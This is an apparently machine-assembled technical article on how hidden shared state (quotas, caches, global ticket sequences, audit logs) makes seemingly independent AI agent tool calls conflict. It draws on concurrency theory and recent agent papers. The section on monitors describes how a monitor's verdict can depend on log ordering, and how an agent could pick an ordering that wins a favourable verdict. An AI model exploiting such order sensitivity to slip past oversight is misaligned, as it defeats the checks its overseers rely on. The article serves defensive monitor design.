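# Hidden shared state that makes seemingly independent AI agent tool calls conflict

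## Tool calls, footprints and the assumption that order does not matter

An AI agent is a language model that can operate external systems, such as a messaging service, a ticket tracker, a database or a cluster of servers. Each request it makes to such a system, together with its arguments and result, is a tool call. When several agents work at once, their tool calls interleave, and two calls that use the same resource may affect each other. Engineers usually judge whether this can happen by comparing lists of the resources each call uses, but these lists leave things out. Two calls whose lists don't overlap may still count toward the same rate limit, read the same cache or write to the same audit log, so their order can matter. Hidden shared state is state that two calls both use but that the list for at least one of them omits.

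### How agents call tools, and why they do it in parallel

A language model only produces text, so another program has to carry out its calls. OpenAI's guide *Function calling* describes the exchange in five steps: the application sends the model a request and a list of available tools; the model returns a tool call; the application executes code with the call's input; the application sends the output back to the model; and the model either answers or makes further calls. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* lists three parts of a call: an identifier, the tool's name and an input object. The application can use the identifier to match a result to its call.

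That matching becomes necessary once a model issues several calls in one turn. Anthropic's model Claude may do this when the operations are independent, for example when a user asks for both the weather and the time. According to Anthropic's *Parallel tool use*, the interface prescribes no order, so the developer can have the application run the calls concurrently, one after another, or in any mixture. The page advises that independent read-only calls are usually safe to run together, and that tools with side effects or shared state may work better in sequence. The developer therefore has to know which calls are independent.

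Several agents working side by side raise the same problem on a larger scale. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *CoAgent* that current systems split a job among sub-agents because a single agent generates its output sequentially and can hold only a limited amount of text in its context. One commercial product coordinates up to a hundred sub-agents. Splitting a job helps only when its parts can be done independently. UT Austin's lecture slides *Parallel subagents* describe an experiment in which sixteen Claude agents wrote a C compiler of about 100,000 lines in two weeks. At one stage all sixteen ran into the same bug, and the extra agents contributed nothing until the engineers gave each one different files to test.

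The example from here on is constructed and as harmless as possible. Agent A, handling a server incident, calls `post_message(channel=ops)`. Agent B, handling invoices, calls `create_ticket(project=billing)`. Neither agent has information about the other.

### The record puts a parallel run in a line

A log of what the two agents did is a list. *AgentLTL* (2026), a framework for checking agents' tool calls against rules, is typical. It represents a run as a finite sequence in which each call has a name, arguments, a result and a position, so all calls are in one total order. Even if A's message and B's ticket were under way at the same moment, one of them has to come first in the list. Which one comes first may depend on network delay, the scheduler or the speed of the logging code.

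The dependencies in a run usually fix much less of the order. They form a partial order, which puts some pairs of events in sequence and leaves other pairs open. A complete list that respects every fixed pair is called a linear extension, and a partial order may have a great many of them. *Repair or Resample?* (2026), a paper on debugging multi-agent systems, treats the logged order as the one linear extension that occurred in the recorded run.

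*De-Linearizing Agent Traces* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from cloud computing. An agent has to create a private network, create a switch and a security group inside it, add a rule to the security group, and start the machines. The rule needs the security group, and the machines need both the switch and the rule. The switch doesn't depend on the security group or its rule, and neither of them depends on the switch. Three of the 120 possible orders therefore work, with the switch second, third or fourth. One successful log shows only one of these orders, so you can't tell from it that the other two would also work. Li and colleagues therefore gathered logs from different language models doing the same task, and inferred from the variation which steps had to come before others and which just happened to.

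### Footprints and the conflict test

Few developers have a stack of varied logs to infer from. The usual method works from the calls themselves. A call's footprint is everything it reads and everything it writes. Write R(x) for the set of things that call x reads and W(x) for the set that it writes. Two calls x and y conflict if one call's writes meet the other's reads or writes:

W(x) ∩ (R(y) ∪ W(y)) ≠ ∅, or W(y) ∩ (R(x) ∪ W(x)) ≠ ∅.

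Lyu and colleagues apply this test to tool calls, and the UT Austin slides apply it to whole tasks. Under the test, two calls that only read never conflict. In the slides' examples, an agent that reads the parser's tests and edits `src/parser.py` does not conflict with one that reads an outline and edits `docs/api.md`. But an agent that edits `src/api.py` conflicts with one that reads that file to write tests for it, even though the two edit different files.

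Agents can conflict even if they never write to the same place, because one may read what another changes. Lyu and colleagues observed this on a live cluster managed with Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. A faulty update had left three services on a bad software image. One agent had to find and repair every affected service. Another had to prepare a trial copy of one of them, using whatever image that service was running. The repairing agent listed the services before the copy existed, and the second agent read the image before the repair and built its copy on it. Both reported success, but the cluster ended with a copy on the known-bad image, ready to take live traffic at the next release. If either agent had finished before the other began, the copy would have ended on the good image. The agents never wrote to the same object, so a rule that checks only writes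 would miss the conflict. The conflict test detects it in two places, since each agent read something that the other changed.

The test needs footprints, and software cannot in general compute them. A call's effects may reach beyond the arguments it names, so Lyu and colleagues have whoever registers a tool state what it reads and writes. The declared footprint is the part of the footprint that the tool's author or the framework has listed in this way. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) likewise rely on declared "scopes" for reads and effects in *Atomix*, a system that groups agents' tool calls into transactions. They note that a scope drawn too narrowly lets conflicting effects through.

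For the running example, suppose the declarations are these:

| Call | Declared reads | Declared writes |
|---|---|---|
| `post_message(channel=ops)` | member list of the ops channel | messages in the ops channel |
| `create_ticket(project=billing)` | settings of the billing project | tickets in the billing project |

The two rows share nothing, so the calls pass the test.

### What it takes for two calls to commute

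The developer uses the conflict test to judge whether calls commute. Two calls commute in a given state if both orders lead to the same final state *and* each call returns the same result in both orders.

People tend to forget the second half of the definition, that each call must return the same result in either order. Suppose an account holds 100 euros, one call deposits 50 and another returns the balance. The account ends at 150 in either order, but the balance call returns 150 if it runs after the deposit and 100 if it runs before, so the two do not commute. In the more familiar opposite failure, two calls overwrite the same setting with different values. Each returns only an acknowledgement whatever the order, but the final state depends on which ran last.

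Results are equally important because an agent acts on them. According to Lyu and colleagues, a value that an agent has read stays in its context as a fixed premise, and the agent keeps reasoning from it after the world has changed. An agent told "100" may decline a payment that an agent told "150" would make, and their later actions then differ too. Lyu and colleagues therefore consider a parallel run correct if running the agents one at a time, in a single order, would produce both the values every agent read and the final state of every object.

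Two calls x and y that pass the conflict test are guaranteed to commute, provided that their footprints are complete and each call's behaviour depends only on what it reads. If x runs first, it writes nothing that y reads, so y reads the same values it would have read by going first. It therefore returns the same result and makes the same writes. The same is true of x when y runs first. Since x and y write to different places, neither overwrites the other, and the final state is the same in either order.

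Calls with overlapping footprints can still commute. For example, two calls that add different names to one unordered list, and return only an acknowledgement, write to the same object, but their order does not matter. When footprints are complete, the test is therefore conservative and sometimes separates calls that could have run together. Li and colleagues describe how, when software executes an inferred plan, an unnecessary dependency only reduces parallelism, while a missing one leads to premature execution and a crash.

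*Auditing Action Settlement in LLM Agent Environments* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested order-dependence in small scenes with six simulated agents on a grid, by fixing each agent's scripted move and processing the moves in all 720 possible orders. When the environment carried out moves one by one, a scene in which agents competed for cells could end in four arrangements. A line of agents, each stepping into the cell that the one ahead was leaving, could end in six. When the environment instead collected all the moves and settled them jointly under fixed priorities, each scene ended in the same arrangement whatever the order. So whether order matters depends on the environment's rules as well as on the agents' requests. In the archived runs with real language models that the team could reconstruct, however, 5,379 proposals contained no two valid claims on the same cell, and the choice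 of rule changed nothing. Order effects may therefore be rare in ordinary operation, at least in environments with as much space as those.

### Independence and classes of orderings

Two calls are independent if they commute in every state in which both can run. (The next section covers pairs that commute in some states but not in others.) The set of all independent pairs is called an independence relation. It is symmetric, meaning that if x is independent of y, then y is independent of x. By convention, no call is independent of itself.

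This relation determines which logs amount to the same run. If two neighbouring calls in a log are independent, swapping them changes nothing that matters. All the orderings that can be reached by repeated swaps of this kind form an equivalence class. The mathematicians Pierre Cartier and Dominique Foata introduced such classes in 1969 for a problem in combinatorics. The computer scientist Antoni Mazurkiewicz later applied them to concurrent programs, so they are now called Mazurkiewicz traces. The name can be confusing because engineers who work on agents use "trace" for a single log.

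Three calls are enough to show the idea. Let a be `post_message(channel=ops)` and b be `create_ticket(project=billing)`, as before, and let c be `list_tickets(project=billing)`, a call that returns all tickets in the billing project. Going by the declared footprints, a is independent of both b and c. Calls b and c are dependent, because the list that c returns includes the new ticket only if b ran first. The six possible orderings fall into two classes:

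| b before c | c before b |
|---|---|
| a b c | a c b |
| b a c | c a b |
| b c a | c b a |

In the left column, swapping a with b turns the first ordering into the second, and swapping a with c turns the second into the third. The right column works the same way. No permitted swap leads from one column to the other, because that would require swapping b with c. Each class contains exactly the linear extensions of one partial order. In the left column's order, b precedes c, and a is unordered relative to both.

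The classes are correct only if the relation that defines them is correct. If a and b turned out to be dependent as well, the only permitted swap would be a with c, and the six orderings would form four classes: `a b c` alone, `c b a` alone, `b a c` with `b c a`, and `a c b` with `c a b`. The one wrong entry in the original relation would have put histories that are not equivalent in the same class.

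*DissProve* (2026), a work on verifying distributed protocols, defines two messages as independent if handling them in either order leads to equivalent states. It adds that the two final states differ in their message history, which records the order. So the definition ignores the history when comparing states, which is reasonable if nothing ever reads the history.

### Happened-before

A second line of theory reaches a similar conclusion but starts from what the participants in a run could observe. Lamport (1978), in *Time, clocks, and the ordering of events in a distributed system*, showed that the relation "happened before" is only a partial order when events take place on separate machines. The idea came from special relativity, where, as Lamport wrote in a later note on the paper, observers can disagree about which of two events came first but agree on whether one could have caused the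 other.

*Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (Aspnes, 2026) defines "happened before" for events in processes that exchange messages. Event e happened before event f if both belong to the same process and e came first there, if e is the sending of a message and f is its receipt, or if a chain of such steps leads from e to f. Two events are concurrent if no chain connects them in either direction.

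Aspnes then proves that reordering the events in a run produces another possible run, provided every happened-before pair stays in its original order. Each process goes through the same events in the same sequence, so the two runs are indistinguishable to every process. The proof follows mostly from the definition of happened-before, whose first clause preserves each process's own sequence and whose second keeps every receipt after its sending. The converse also holds, so the permitted reorderings are exactly those that are indistinguishable to every process.

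The running example has four processes: the two agents, the messaging service and the ticket service. Each tool call is a chain of four events, in which the agent sends a request, the service receives it, the service sends a reply and the agent receives the reply. If no message passes between the two chains, the lemma allows all 70 ways of interleaving them, and none of the four processes can distinguish one from another. Had both agents called a single service, the first clause would have fixed the order of that service's events and ruled out most of the 70. The result therefore holds only if every process and every message between processes has been counted. A fifth process that received messages from both services, for example, could detect which came first.

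Timestamps do not always help here. Lamport's simple logical clock numbers events so that if one event happened before another, it gets the lower number. But the clock also gives different numbers to many concurrent events, so a log sorted by those numbers lists them in an arbitrary order. Vector clocks, which keep one counter per process, recover the happened-before relation exactly but require much more bookkeeping.

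### Monitors and the reordering test

A monitor reads a record of what agents did and judges it. It may be a set of fixed rules, as in *AgentLTL*, or a language model instructed to look for misconduct. Either way, it receives only one of the many linear logs that the same run could have produced.

If a monitor's verdict changes when independent calls trade places, the verdict partly depends on network delay. Two identical runs may then get different verdicts, and an agent, or whoever assembles the record, may be able to choose an order that gets a favourable one. A monitor should still take some account of order, because approving a payment before making it is different from making it and then seeking approval. But it should give the same verdict to all orderings within an equivalence class.

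Monitors can fail by being too rigid about order. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that grade tool use, describes an agent that had to compute two deviations and combine them into a score. The agent computed the deviations in a different order from the reference answer. A program that compared the sequences position by position gave a match of 0.33, while the language model QwQ-32B gave full marks on the grounds that the individual deviations come first and the combination after. The benchmark's discussion treats both judgments as defensible, but in a safety monitor the position-by-position comparison would raise false alarms.

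A reordering test checks whether a monitor's verdict depends on the order of independent calls. The tester swaps adjacent independent calls in a log to produce an equivalent log, submits both to the monitor and compares the verdicts. Because a language model may answer differently when given the same text twice, the tester also resubmits the unchanged log to measure this baseline disagreement, and counts only the disagreement above it.

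In *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, Bounite and Iklassov (2026) tested seven language models as gatekeepers. Each model saw 98 proposed tool calls, each with a policy and a conversation as evidence, and had to allow the call, block it or refer it to the user. Only the order of the evidence varied; the content stayed the same to the byte. Six of the seven models changed their decision on between 17% and 91% of the proposals, while the steadiest, Gemini 3.8 Flash, did so on 7%. For the six, two random orders produced different decisions in 7–47% of comparisons, against 0–2.8% for two identical presentations, so chance explains little of the effect. The changes were not all borderline cases, since for the three steadiest models every change was between allowing and blocking. The experiment shows that order alone can change such models' decisions considerably, but it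 shuffled parts of an evidence packet, not concurrent tool calls, and does not show how often reordering an agent log would mislead a monitor.

As a remedy, Bounite and Iklassov showed the model the evidence in three shuffled orders and accepted a decision only when all three answers agreed. Contradictory decisions on the same request fell from 3–47% of proposals to 0–2%, although the gate abstained on 5–65% of them, depending on the model. A developer could do the same with agent logs, or sort every log into a standard order before passing it to the monitor.

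All of these measures require someone to declare beforehand which orderings are equivalent. Bounite and Iklassov state that the evaluator declares the equivalence before the runs, and that order counts as content if a claim concerns a system in which the order is fixed. The declaration is fairly easy to defend for an evidence packet, but for tool calls it has to come from an independence relation, which in practice comes from declared footprints. The UT Austin slides include a warning, beside their worked example of the conflict test, that a shared invariant can couple agents even when their files differ.

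In the running example, a monitor built this way would treat "message, then ticket" and "ticket, then message" as the same history, and a reordering test would count any difference between the monitor's verdicts as a defect. Both treat the orders as equivalent because someone listed the ops channel and the billing project in different rows of a table. The assumption being examined is that the order of two calls does not matter if their declared footprints are separate.

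## How undeclared shared state defeats the argument from separate footprints

A developer who lets two calls run in either order, or who sets up a monitor to treat both orders alike, relies on three premises:

1. Completeness: the declared footprints list everything that each call reads and writes.
2. Commutation: two calls commute if their footprints are complete and pass the conflict test.
3. Invariance: whatever the monitor should judge is the same for every ordering in an equivalence class.

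If all three premises hold, swapping the two calls should not change the monitor's verdict. The commutation premise is a theorem, so if two calls pass the test and still affect each other, the fault is in the declarations or in the theorem's conditions. Hidden shared state makes the completeness premise false.

An observer can make the invariance premise false even when the footprints are complete. Suppose a company requires that its ops team hear about an incident before a ticket about it reaches the billing department. Reversing the order of agent A's message to ops and agent B's ticket to billing changes neither their contents nor where they end up, but a person watching both can tell whether the company followed its rule. Adding resources to the footprints would not help, because the rule is about the order itself.

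### Why complete, separate footprints are enough

Treat a state as a list that gives every object in the system a value. The proof needs two facts about a call x with read set R(x) and write set W(x):

- x changes nothing outside W(x).
- In any two states that agree on R(x), x returns the same result and makes the same writes.

If x and y pass the conflict test, neither changes anything the other reads, so each returns the same result and makes the same writes in either order. The final states are also equal, because W(x) and W(y) don't overlap and nothing outside them changes.

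Because a refusal counts as a result, a call's read set includes whatever decides whether the service accepts the call, such as a permission or a remaining budget. The proof also extends from a pair of calls to a whole log. After the swapped pair has run, the system is in the same state as it would be in the original order, so every later call proceeds unchanged. Repeating such swaps covers all the orderings in the class.

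The proof, like the model used by Lyu and colleagues, treats calls as atomic, meaning that each takes effect at a single moment. But real calls can keep working after they return. Lyu and colleagues give the example of `kubectl apply`, which sends a desired configuration to a Kubernetes cluster and sets off a background loop that keeps adjusting the cluster to match. Overlap between calls is harmless if the footprint includes these delayed effects, because each step of one call then commutes with each step of the other. A footprint that covers only what the call did before returning is incomplete.

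The calls must also be deterministic. A tool that picks a random file name will return different results on two runs whatever the order, so comparing the two orders means little unless the tester fixes the random choice. If two tools draw from one random-number generator with a fixed seed, the first caller gets the first number and the second caller gets the next. The generator is a shared object that neither tool's author thought to list.

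The completeness premise is easy to overlook because careful researchers state it as an assumption without discussing it further. Lyu and colleagues prove that their coordination software makes a parallel run equivalent to a serial one. One condition of the proof is that every action on shared state goes through a registered tool and stays inside that tool's declared footprint, so the proof does not cover a tool that touches anything outside its footprint.

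### Visible and hidden state

For a given pair of calls, we can split the state into two parts, (v, h). The hidden part h contains every object that at least one of the calls touches without declaring it. The visible part v contains everything else. The result and writes of a call that starts from (v, h) may depend on both parts, but the conflict test covers only v.

Many omissions are harmless. A hidden object cannot make two calls conflict if only one of them touches it or if both only read it. Even two writes to the same hidden object may be harmless, as when each call adds one to a usage counter and neither returns the count. A shared hidden object causes a conflict only if at least one call changes it in a way that affects the other call or the final state.

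Ticket numbers provide a simple, invented example. Agent A now calls `create_ticket(project=ops)` while agent B calls `create_ticket(project=billing)`. Each call declares that it reads its own project's settings and writes its own project's tickets, so the two pass the conflict test. But the tracker numbers all tickets from one global sequence, and the next number is 101. The tracker returns only "done" for each call, and it keeps ticket numbers in a central register instead of in the projects.

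| After both creations | Ops ticket first | Billing ticket first |
|---|---|---|
| Ops project | one ticket, "disk full" | one ticket, "disk full" |
| Billing project | one ticket, "invoice missing" | one ticket, "invoice missing" |
| Next number | 103 | 103 |
| Central register | 101 is ops, 102 is billing | 101 is billing, 102 is ops |
| `get_ticket(102)` returns | "invoice missing" | "disk full" |

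Both orders return the same results and leave the same visible state. The sequence also ends at the same number, so checking the counter would not reveal a difference. The runs end in (v, h₁) and (v, h₂), which differ only in the register, and the difference doesn't show until a third call looks up a ticket by number. `get_ticket(102)` returns different results in the two runs, and `close_ticket(102)` would close the invoice ticket in one and the disk ticket in the other.

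If nobody had ever used the numbers, the two hidden states would have been interchangeable and the swap harmless. Whether it is safe to swap two calls can therefore depend on which other tools the system has. Adding a lookup-by-number tool to the tracker would make a safe swap unsafe, even if both creation calls and their declared footprints stayed the same.

A fuller declaration would have listed the sequence and the register for both calls. Lyu and colleagues class the creation of an entry under a server-assigned identifier as a read-modify-write, whose effect depends on what was there before, rather than a blind write, which sets a value regardless of the old one. Repeating the call shows which kind it is, because a repeated creation makes a second entry while a repeated blind write changes nothing further. By that test `create_ticket` must read something before it writes, and a tool author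 who looked for what it reads would find the number sequence. In a tracker that numbered each project separately, the two calls would not share a sequence.

### Through results, through later state, through an observer

Because of hidden shared state and observers, the order of two calls can affect what each call returns, what state remains, or what anyone outside learns. We can classify a pair by running both orders from the same state and comparing all three.

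Two calls depend on each other *through results* if at least one of them returns something different when the order changes. Most trackers return the number of a new ticket, so A's call returns 101 in one order and 102 in the other. The log records results, so an investigator can see this kind of dependence by rerunning the calls in the other order.

Dependence *through later state* leaves both results unchanged but makes the final states differ, as in the table above. An investigator who stops after the two calls will miss it.

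Two calls can still depend on each other *through what an observer sees*, even when both orders give the same results and final state. A person or program outside the calls learns which came first and may treat the two orders differently. Such calls commute, and correcting their footprints will not make an order-based rule give the same outcome for both orders.

Whether something counts as part of the later state or as an observer depends on where the analyst sets the system boundary. If you count a colleague's memory as an object in the system, both calls write to it and the final states differ. A more useful boundary includes only what the agents' tools can reach. An audit log that none of these tools can read then matters only through its outside readers. If a developer gives an agent a tool for searching the log, the log becomes part of the later state. *DissProve* excludes the message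 history when it compares states, effectively placing it outside the boundary.

| Channel | Through results | Through later state | Through an observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quota | one call gets the last unit and the other fails | only the successful call's work exists | whoever watches usage learns which call failed |
| Bill | a spending cap may stop the later call | a discount or price band may apply to a different call | an itemised bill may list charges in order |
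| Clock | a call that returns the time returns a later one if it runs second | stored dates and expiry times differ | timestamps reveal the order |
| Cache | a call may return an old copy or a fresh one | different entries remain in the cache | response times may differ |
| Audit log | only if a call returns its position in the log | entries stand in a different order for any tool that reads them | a reader of the log learns the order |
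| Outside observer | none | none, unless the observer acts on the order | the observer learns the order directly |

The entries are possibilities. Whether a quota or a cache makes a difference on a given occasion depends on the state it is in.

### Calls that commute only in some states

The calls `get_ticket(102)` and `create_ticket(project=ops)` commute unless the next number in the sequence is 102. In that case, the lookup returns "not found" if it runs before the creation and the new ticket if it runs after. If the next number is larger, ticket 102 already exists, and if it is smaller, ticket 102 won't exist even after the creation, so the order doesn't change the lookup's result. Calls that commute in some states but not in others are conditionally independent.

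Katz and Peled developed the idea for concurrent programs in *Defining conditional independence using collapses* (1992). They use predicates, which are conditions on the global state, to mark the contexts in which operations commute, so two operations may be independent in one context and dependent in another. The predicates determine which execution histories are equivalent, and each equivalence class is called a conditional trace. Different predicates can give the same programming language different semantics, each extending the older standard definitions. Katz and Peled apply this approach in a method for proving total correctness, meaning that a program finishes and its outcome is right.

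Conditional independence complicates the classes of orderings that a monitor relies on. Start with n at 101 and this log:

`get_ticket(102)`, `create_ticket(project=ops)`, `create_ticket(project=ops)`

The lookup can be swapped with the first creation, because ticket 102 doesn't exist before or after it, but not then with the second, because n has reached 102 by that point. A fixed list of independent pairs can't record that the same kind of swap is valid at one point in the log and invalid at the next. The developer would need to know n at each position, and n is part of the hidden state.

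Without that knowledge, the developer has two crude options. One is to treat the calls as dependent, which is safe but forbids a swap that is almost always harmless. The other is to treat them as independent, which is wrong in the one state where order matters. Quotas create the same problem. If calls report only success or failure, two of them commute when the quota has room for both, but not when it has room for only one. A developer who tries both orders on a lightly used account will find no difference.

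### Communication outside the system

Researchers in distributed systems met the same problem. They derive the happened-before relation from the messages a system records, so the relation omits any influence that travels by another route.

Lamport described the consequence as anomalous behaviour in *Time, Clocks and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (1978). A person issues request A on one computer, then telephones a friend in another city, who issues request B on a second computer. Request B may well receive the lower timestamp and be ordered first, because the phone call is not a message in the system. A happened before B if the phone call is included, but the two requests are concurrent when only the system's own events are considered. No algorithm that uses only those events, without relating them to outside events, can guarantee that A is ordered first.

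The same paper offers two remedies. The people involved can bring the missing information into the system: the caller passes on the timestamp of request A, and the friend asks for a later one. Otherwise the designer can use physical clocks that agree closely enough. Let ε be a bound on the difference between any two clocks, κ a bound on the error in their rates, and μ a lower bound on the time that any influence takes to get from one process to another, by whatever route. If clocks are only ever set forward, anomalous behaviour is impossible when

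ε / (1 − κ) ≤ μ.

For a typical crystal clock, κ is at most about one in a million, so the condition is nearly that the clocks differ by less than the time the fastest influence takes to travel. Almost any clocks are accurate enough when that influence is a phone call that takes ten seconds, but two programs that communicate through shared memory need clocks that agree much more closely.

Timestamps show which event came first, but not whether it influenced the other. *Causality is Graphically Simple* (Baquero, 2020) gives the example of a couple planning an evening out. One of them books dinner through a reservation system and phones the other, who then books the cinema through the same system. The system cannot detect that the first booking caused the second. Physical time can only approximate such external causality, since it also orders unrelated events. The happened-before relation also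 includes pairs of events in which the first did not influence the second. In Baquero's example, one line of a program assigns a value to a variable and the next line tests a different variable, so the assignment happens before the test without affecting it.

Applied to agents, the telephone example shows the difference between commutation, which is about whether calls have the same effect in either order, and happened-before, which is about which calls could have influenced which. Suppose an operator reads agent A's message in the ops channel and phones the billing department, whose staff then ask agent B for a ticket. The two agents' calls may commute, because the same message and ticket would exist in either order. But the message was the reason for the ticket, and a log reordered to put the ticket first would no longer show the message as a possible reason. If a monitor has to judge whether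 B had grounds for its ticket, the two log entries shouldn't be swapped just because the calls commute.

In 1993 David Cheriton and Dale Skeen argued against building distributed systems on a communication layer that delivers messages in an order consistent with happened-before (causal ordering), or in one identical order to every recipient (total ordering). According to a summary by a reading group at MIT CSAIL, they objected that ordered delivery has high overhead, does not make groups of messages take effect as a unit, and gives weaker guarantees than many applications need. The objection most relevant here is that a group of machines almost always has hidden channels, such as a shared database or memory that several threads use.

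Their database example is set in a factory. One copy of a control program handles a request to start processing a batch, and shortly afterwards a second copy handles a request to stop it. The copies record their changes in a shared database, "start" before "stop", and then each broadcasts its change. Because the copies exchanged no messages, the communication layer treats the broadcasts as unrelated and may deliver "stop" first.

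In another example, the channel is a fire. A furnace controller broadcasts "fire", a separate monitoring program broadcasts "fire out", and the controller broadcasts "fire" again when a second fire starts. A machine that receives "fire out" last will wrongly register that nothing is burning. The MIT CSAIL group calls this example contrived, and the database case is more persuasive because programs often share databases. Cheriton and Skeen's remedy was to put ordering information into the application's own state. If each batch record carries a version number, the messages themselves expose the hidden object, and any recipient can put them in the right order however they arrive.

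Ken Birman, whose Isis system provided ordered communication, replied in *A Response to Cheriton and Skeen's Criticism* that their account of ordering was distorted and incomplete, and their treatment of Isis unfair. The MIT CSAIL group reports that he faulted the critics for considering ordering in isolation, when designers should combine it with other techniques such as virtual synchrony, which coordinates message delivery with changes in a group's membership. Birman also held that application developers should not have to work out their ordering needs themselves. According to a summary on the website Papers We Love, he maintained that examples with external communication do not invalidate the guarantees a system does provide.

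A causal guarantee covers the messages within its scope, and it can be worth having even if other routes exist. But the argument from separate footprints relies on inferring, from the absence of a recorded link, that two agent tool calls cannot affect each other. One unrecorded link is enough to break that inference. The dispute over cost and convenience does not affect this problem.

### Ordinary races

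Many conflicts between agents involve no hidden state. In a race, two activities use the same object, at least one of them changes it, and nothing fixes which comes first. If the declarations are complete, the conflict test will find the race. One example is the Kubernetes incident that Lyu and colleagues measured, in which one agent repaired services while another built a trial copy (a "canary") from a faulty image.

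The two agents wrote to separate objects, which satisfies a common precaution. Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, for example, prompts members of an agent team to work on non-overlapping sets of files, according to Lyu and colleagues. But this precaution doesn't cover reads. Database theorists draw an arrow between two transactions whenever the order of their operations on an object matters. One case is the antidependency, in which one transaction reads an object and another then changes it, so the reader must come first in any equivalent serial order. If the arrows contain no cycle, the run is equivalent to some serial order.

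In the canary case, two antidependencies point in opposite directions. The repairing agent made its listing before the canary existed, so the repair must come first. But the other agent read the image at 4.5 seconds, before the repair at 8.2 seconds, so the canary must come before the repair. These antidependencies form a cycle, so no serial order produces the final state. Each step was correct when it ran, and Lyu and colleagues argue that a stronger model would have acted the same way. The repairing agent's closing check listed the new canary, but the agent judged it outside the incident it had to fix.

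Both arrows can be drawn if the tools declare all their reads and writes. When Lyu and colleagues replayed the case under their coordination software, the software detected from the declared footprints that the repair had changed something the other agent had read, and notified that agent. The agent read the image again and corrected the canary with a single call. The run ended in the right state and took 32.8 seconds, compared with 50.2 seconds when the agents ran one after the other. If the tool that read the image had not declared that read, the software would have had no reader to notify, and the same sequence of events would have been a case of hidden shared state instead of an ordinary race.

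In the same experiments, agents running without coordination reached an acceptable outcome in only 13% of trials across ten workloads. Lyu and colleagues built each workload by taking a benchmark task and adding a second agent whose task they chose to conflict with it, so the figure gives some idea of how much damage ordinary conflicts do once they occur. It is little help in estimating how often agents conflict in ordinary use, and it does not measure hidden shared state, because the declarations covered the objects in question.

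### Covert channels

Quotas, bills and locks also appear in the computer security literature as ways to smuggle information. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considers a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data. He lists ways the program could leak the data to the program's owner, even without permission to contact the owner openly. He sorts them into storage that one program can write and another can read, legitimate channels such as the bill for the service, and covert channels, which nobody intended for communication, such as the load a program puts on the machine.

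In one of the storage cases, a confined program sends information through a file it can only read. Suppose the operating system refuses to let one program write to a file while another has it open for reading. By opening the file or leaving it closed, the confined program determines whether the file's owner can open it for writing. With one such file for the data and two more to signal "bit ready" and "bit received", the program can send the owner a message of any length, one bit at a time. Opening the file changes its lock, but a declared footprint that lists only the file's contents would omit the lock.

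Lampson's problem requires a sender that encodes a message and a receiver that knows the code, but hidden shared state can cause conflicts without either. Two honest agents that draw ticket numbers from one sequence have no message to send and may not know of each other, yet their calls fail to commute. A leak is measured by how much information gets through. Lampson estimates that restricting the form of a bill could cut the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, which may be tolerable. Commutation needs a different measure, because a single bit may be too much if it decides which agent's request succeeds.

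The remedies are more alike than the problems. Under Lampson's masking rule, the caller determines everything a confined program puts into its bill or its load on the machine, so the program cannot encode a message in either. A similar step prevents the accident with ticket numbers. If the tracker reserves number 101 for agent A and 102 for agent B before either starts, the order of their calls no longer affects which ticket gets which number.

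Masking works only for channels that somebody has identified. Lampson argued that a trustworthy operating system has to enumerate all possible channels and block each one. There are surprisingly many, though finitely many, and he doubted that any rigorous method could find them all in a system of even moderate complexity. His own list held only the cases he had thought of. A tool author who writes down a footprint is in much the same position, because the footprint includes only the shared state the author thought of.

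## How declared footprints are made and how often they are wrong

The conflict test compares declarations of what each call reads and writes. A tool's author can write these declarations, an adapter can derive them from the call's arguments, or a server can reconstruct them from the requests that pass through it. Many tools have only a flag such as "read-only". Each method leaves out different information, and the few researchers who have counted the omissions did so mostly in tests designed to provoke them.

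### Footprints that someone writes down

A database can usually work out from a query's text which tables it will read and which it will change. This is harder to do for programs in general, so Lyu and colleagues require whoever registers a tool in their system, CoAgent, to declare its footprint. They call this the latent object schema assumption, and it presupposes that the outside world divides into objects someone can name and that whoever registers a tool knows which of them it reads and writes.

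CoAgent keeps its objects in a tree. Some objects already have names in the target system, such as files, and others are groupings that agents reason about, such as a whole cluster. CoAgent adds an object to the tree when a tool call first refers to it. If no tool call referred to the ticket tracker's global number sequence, the sequence would stay out of the tree and the conflict test would have nothing to compare.

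The software does prevent an agent from declaring one file and sending a request about another. The agent fills in named slots, and the framework ties each slot to a declared object and builds the request from the slots. But the framework doesn't control what the service does with the request. `create_ticket(project=billing)` would pass the check, and the new ticket would still get its number from the global sequence.

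Writing footprints by hand for every possible command would be a lot of work, so Lyu and colleagues give the job to a second language-model agent, the ToolSmith, which may read the target system but not change it. When a working agent needs an action that no tool covers, the ToolSmith examines the proposed command, marks its reads and writes, and attaches a way to undo it. Over 71 tasks in diagnosing and repairing cloud services, it built 25 tools, and the agents using them passed 63 tasks, compared with 45 for an agent with an unrestricted command line. These results show that the tools were useful, but they are weak evidence that the footprints were accurate, because a missing read does no harm while a single agent has the cluster to itself. Lyu and colleagues give no error rate for the declarations.

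### Two names for one object

Atomix groups tool calls into transactions. An adapter between the agent and each tool derives the call's scopes (the resources it reads or affects) from the call's arguments. Mohammadi and colleagues wrote 20 adapters whose scope extractors total 134 lines, or about seven lines per tool. If an adapter can't determine the exact resource before the call runs, it registers everything the call might touch and narrows the scope once the result arrives.

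An adapter can extract the right argument and still miss a conflict, because one object may have several names. Suppose agent A calls `update_project(id=7)`, agent B calls `create_ticket(project=billing)`, and project 7 is the billing project. A program that compares "7" with "billing" as text will find no overlap. The usual remedy is to convert each object's names to one standard name, called its canonical form, before comparing.

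Mohammadi and colleagues tested this with 28 cases that should conflict. The cases covered file paths, records from the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, elements of web pages, and dependencies between reads and writes. They compared four ways of handling scopes:

| Method | Conflicts missed, out of 28 | False conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical names | 0 | 0 |
| Names compared as plain text | 12 | 0 |
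| Fine-grained scopes, with no check for overlap | 12 | 0 |
| One global scope for everything | 0 | 28 |

The global scope makes every call conflict with every other, so it misses no real conflicts but flags every harmless pair. Its 28 false conflicts therefore mainly reflect how many harmless pairs the suite contained, a number the team does not state.

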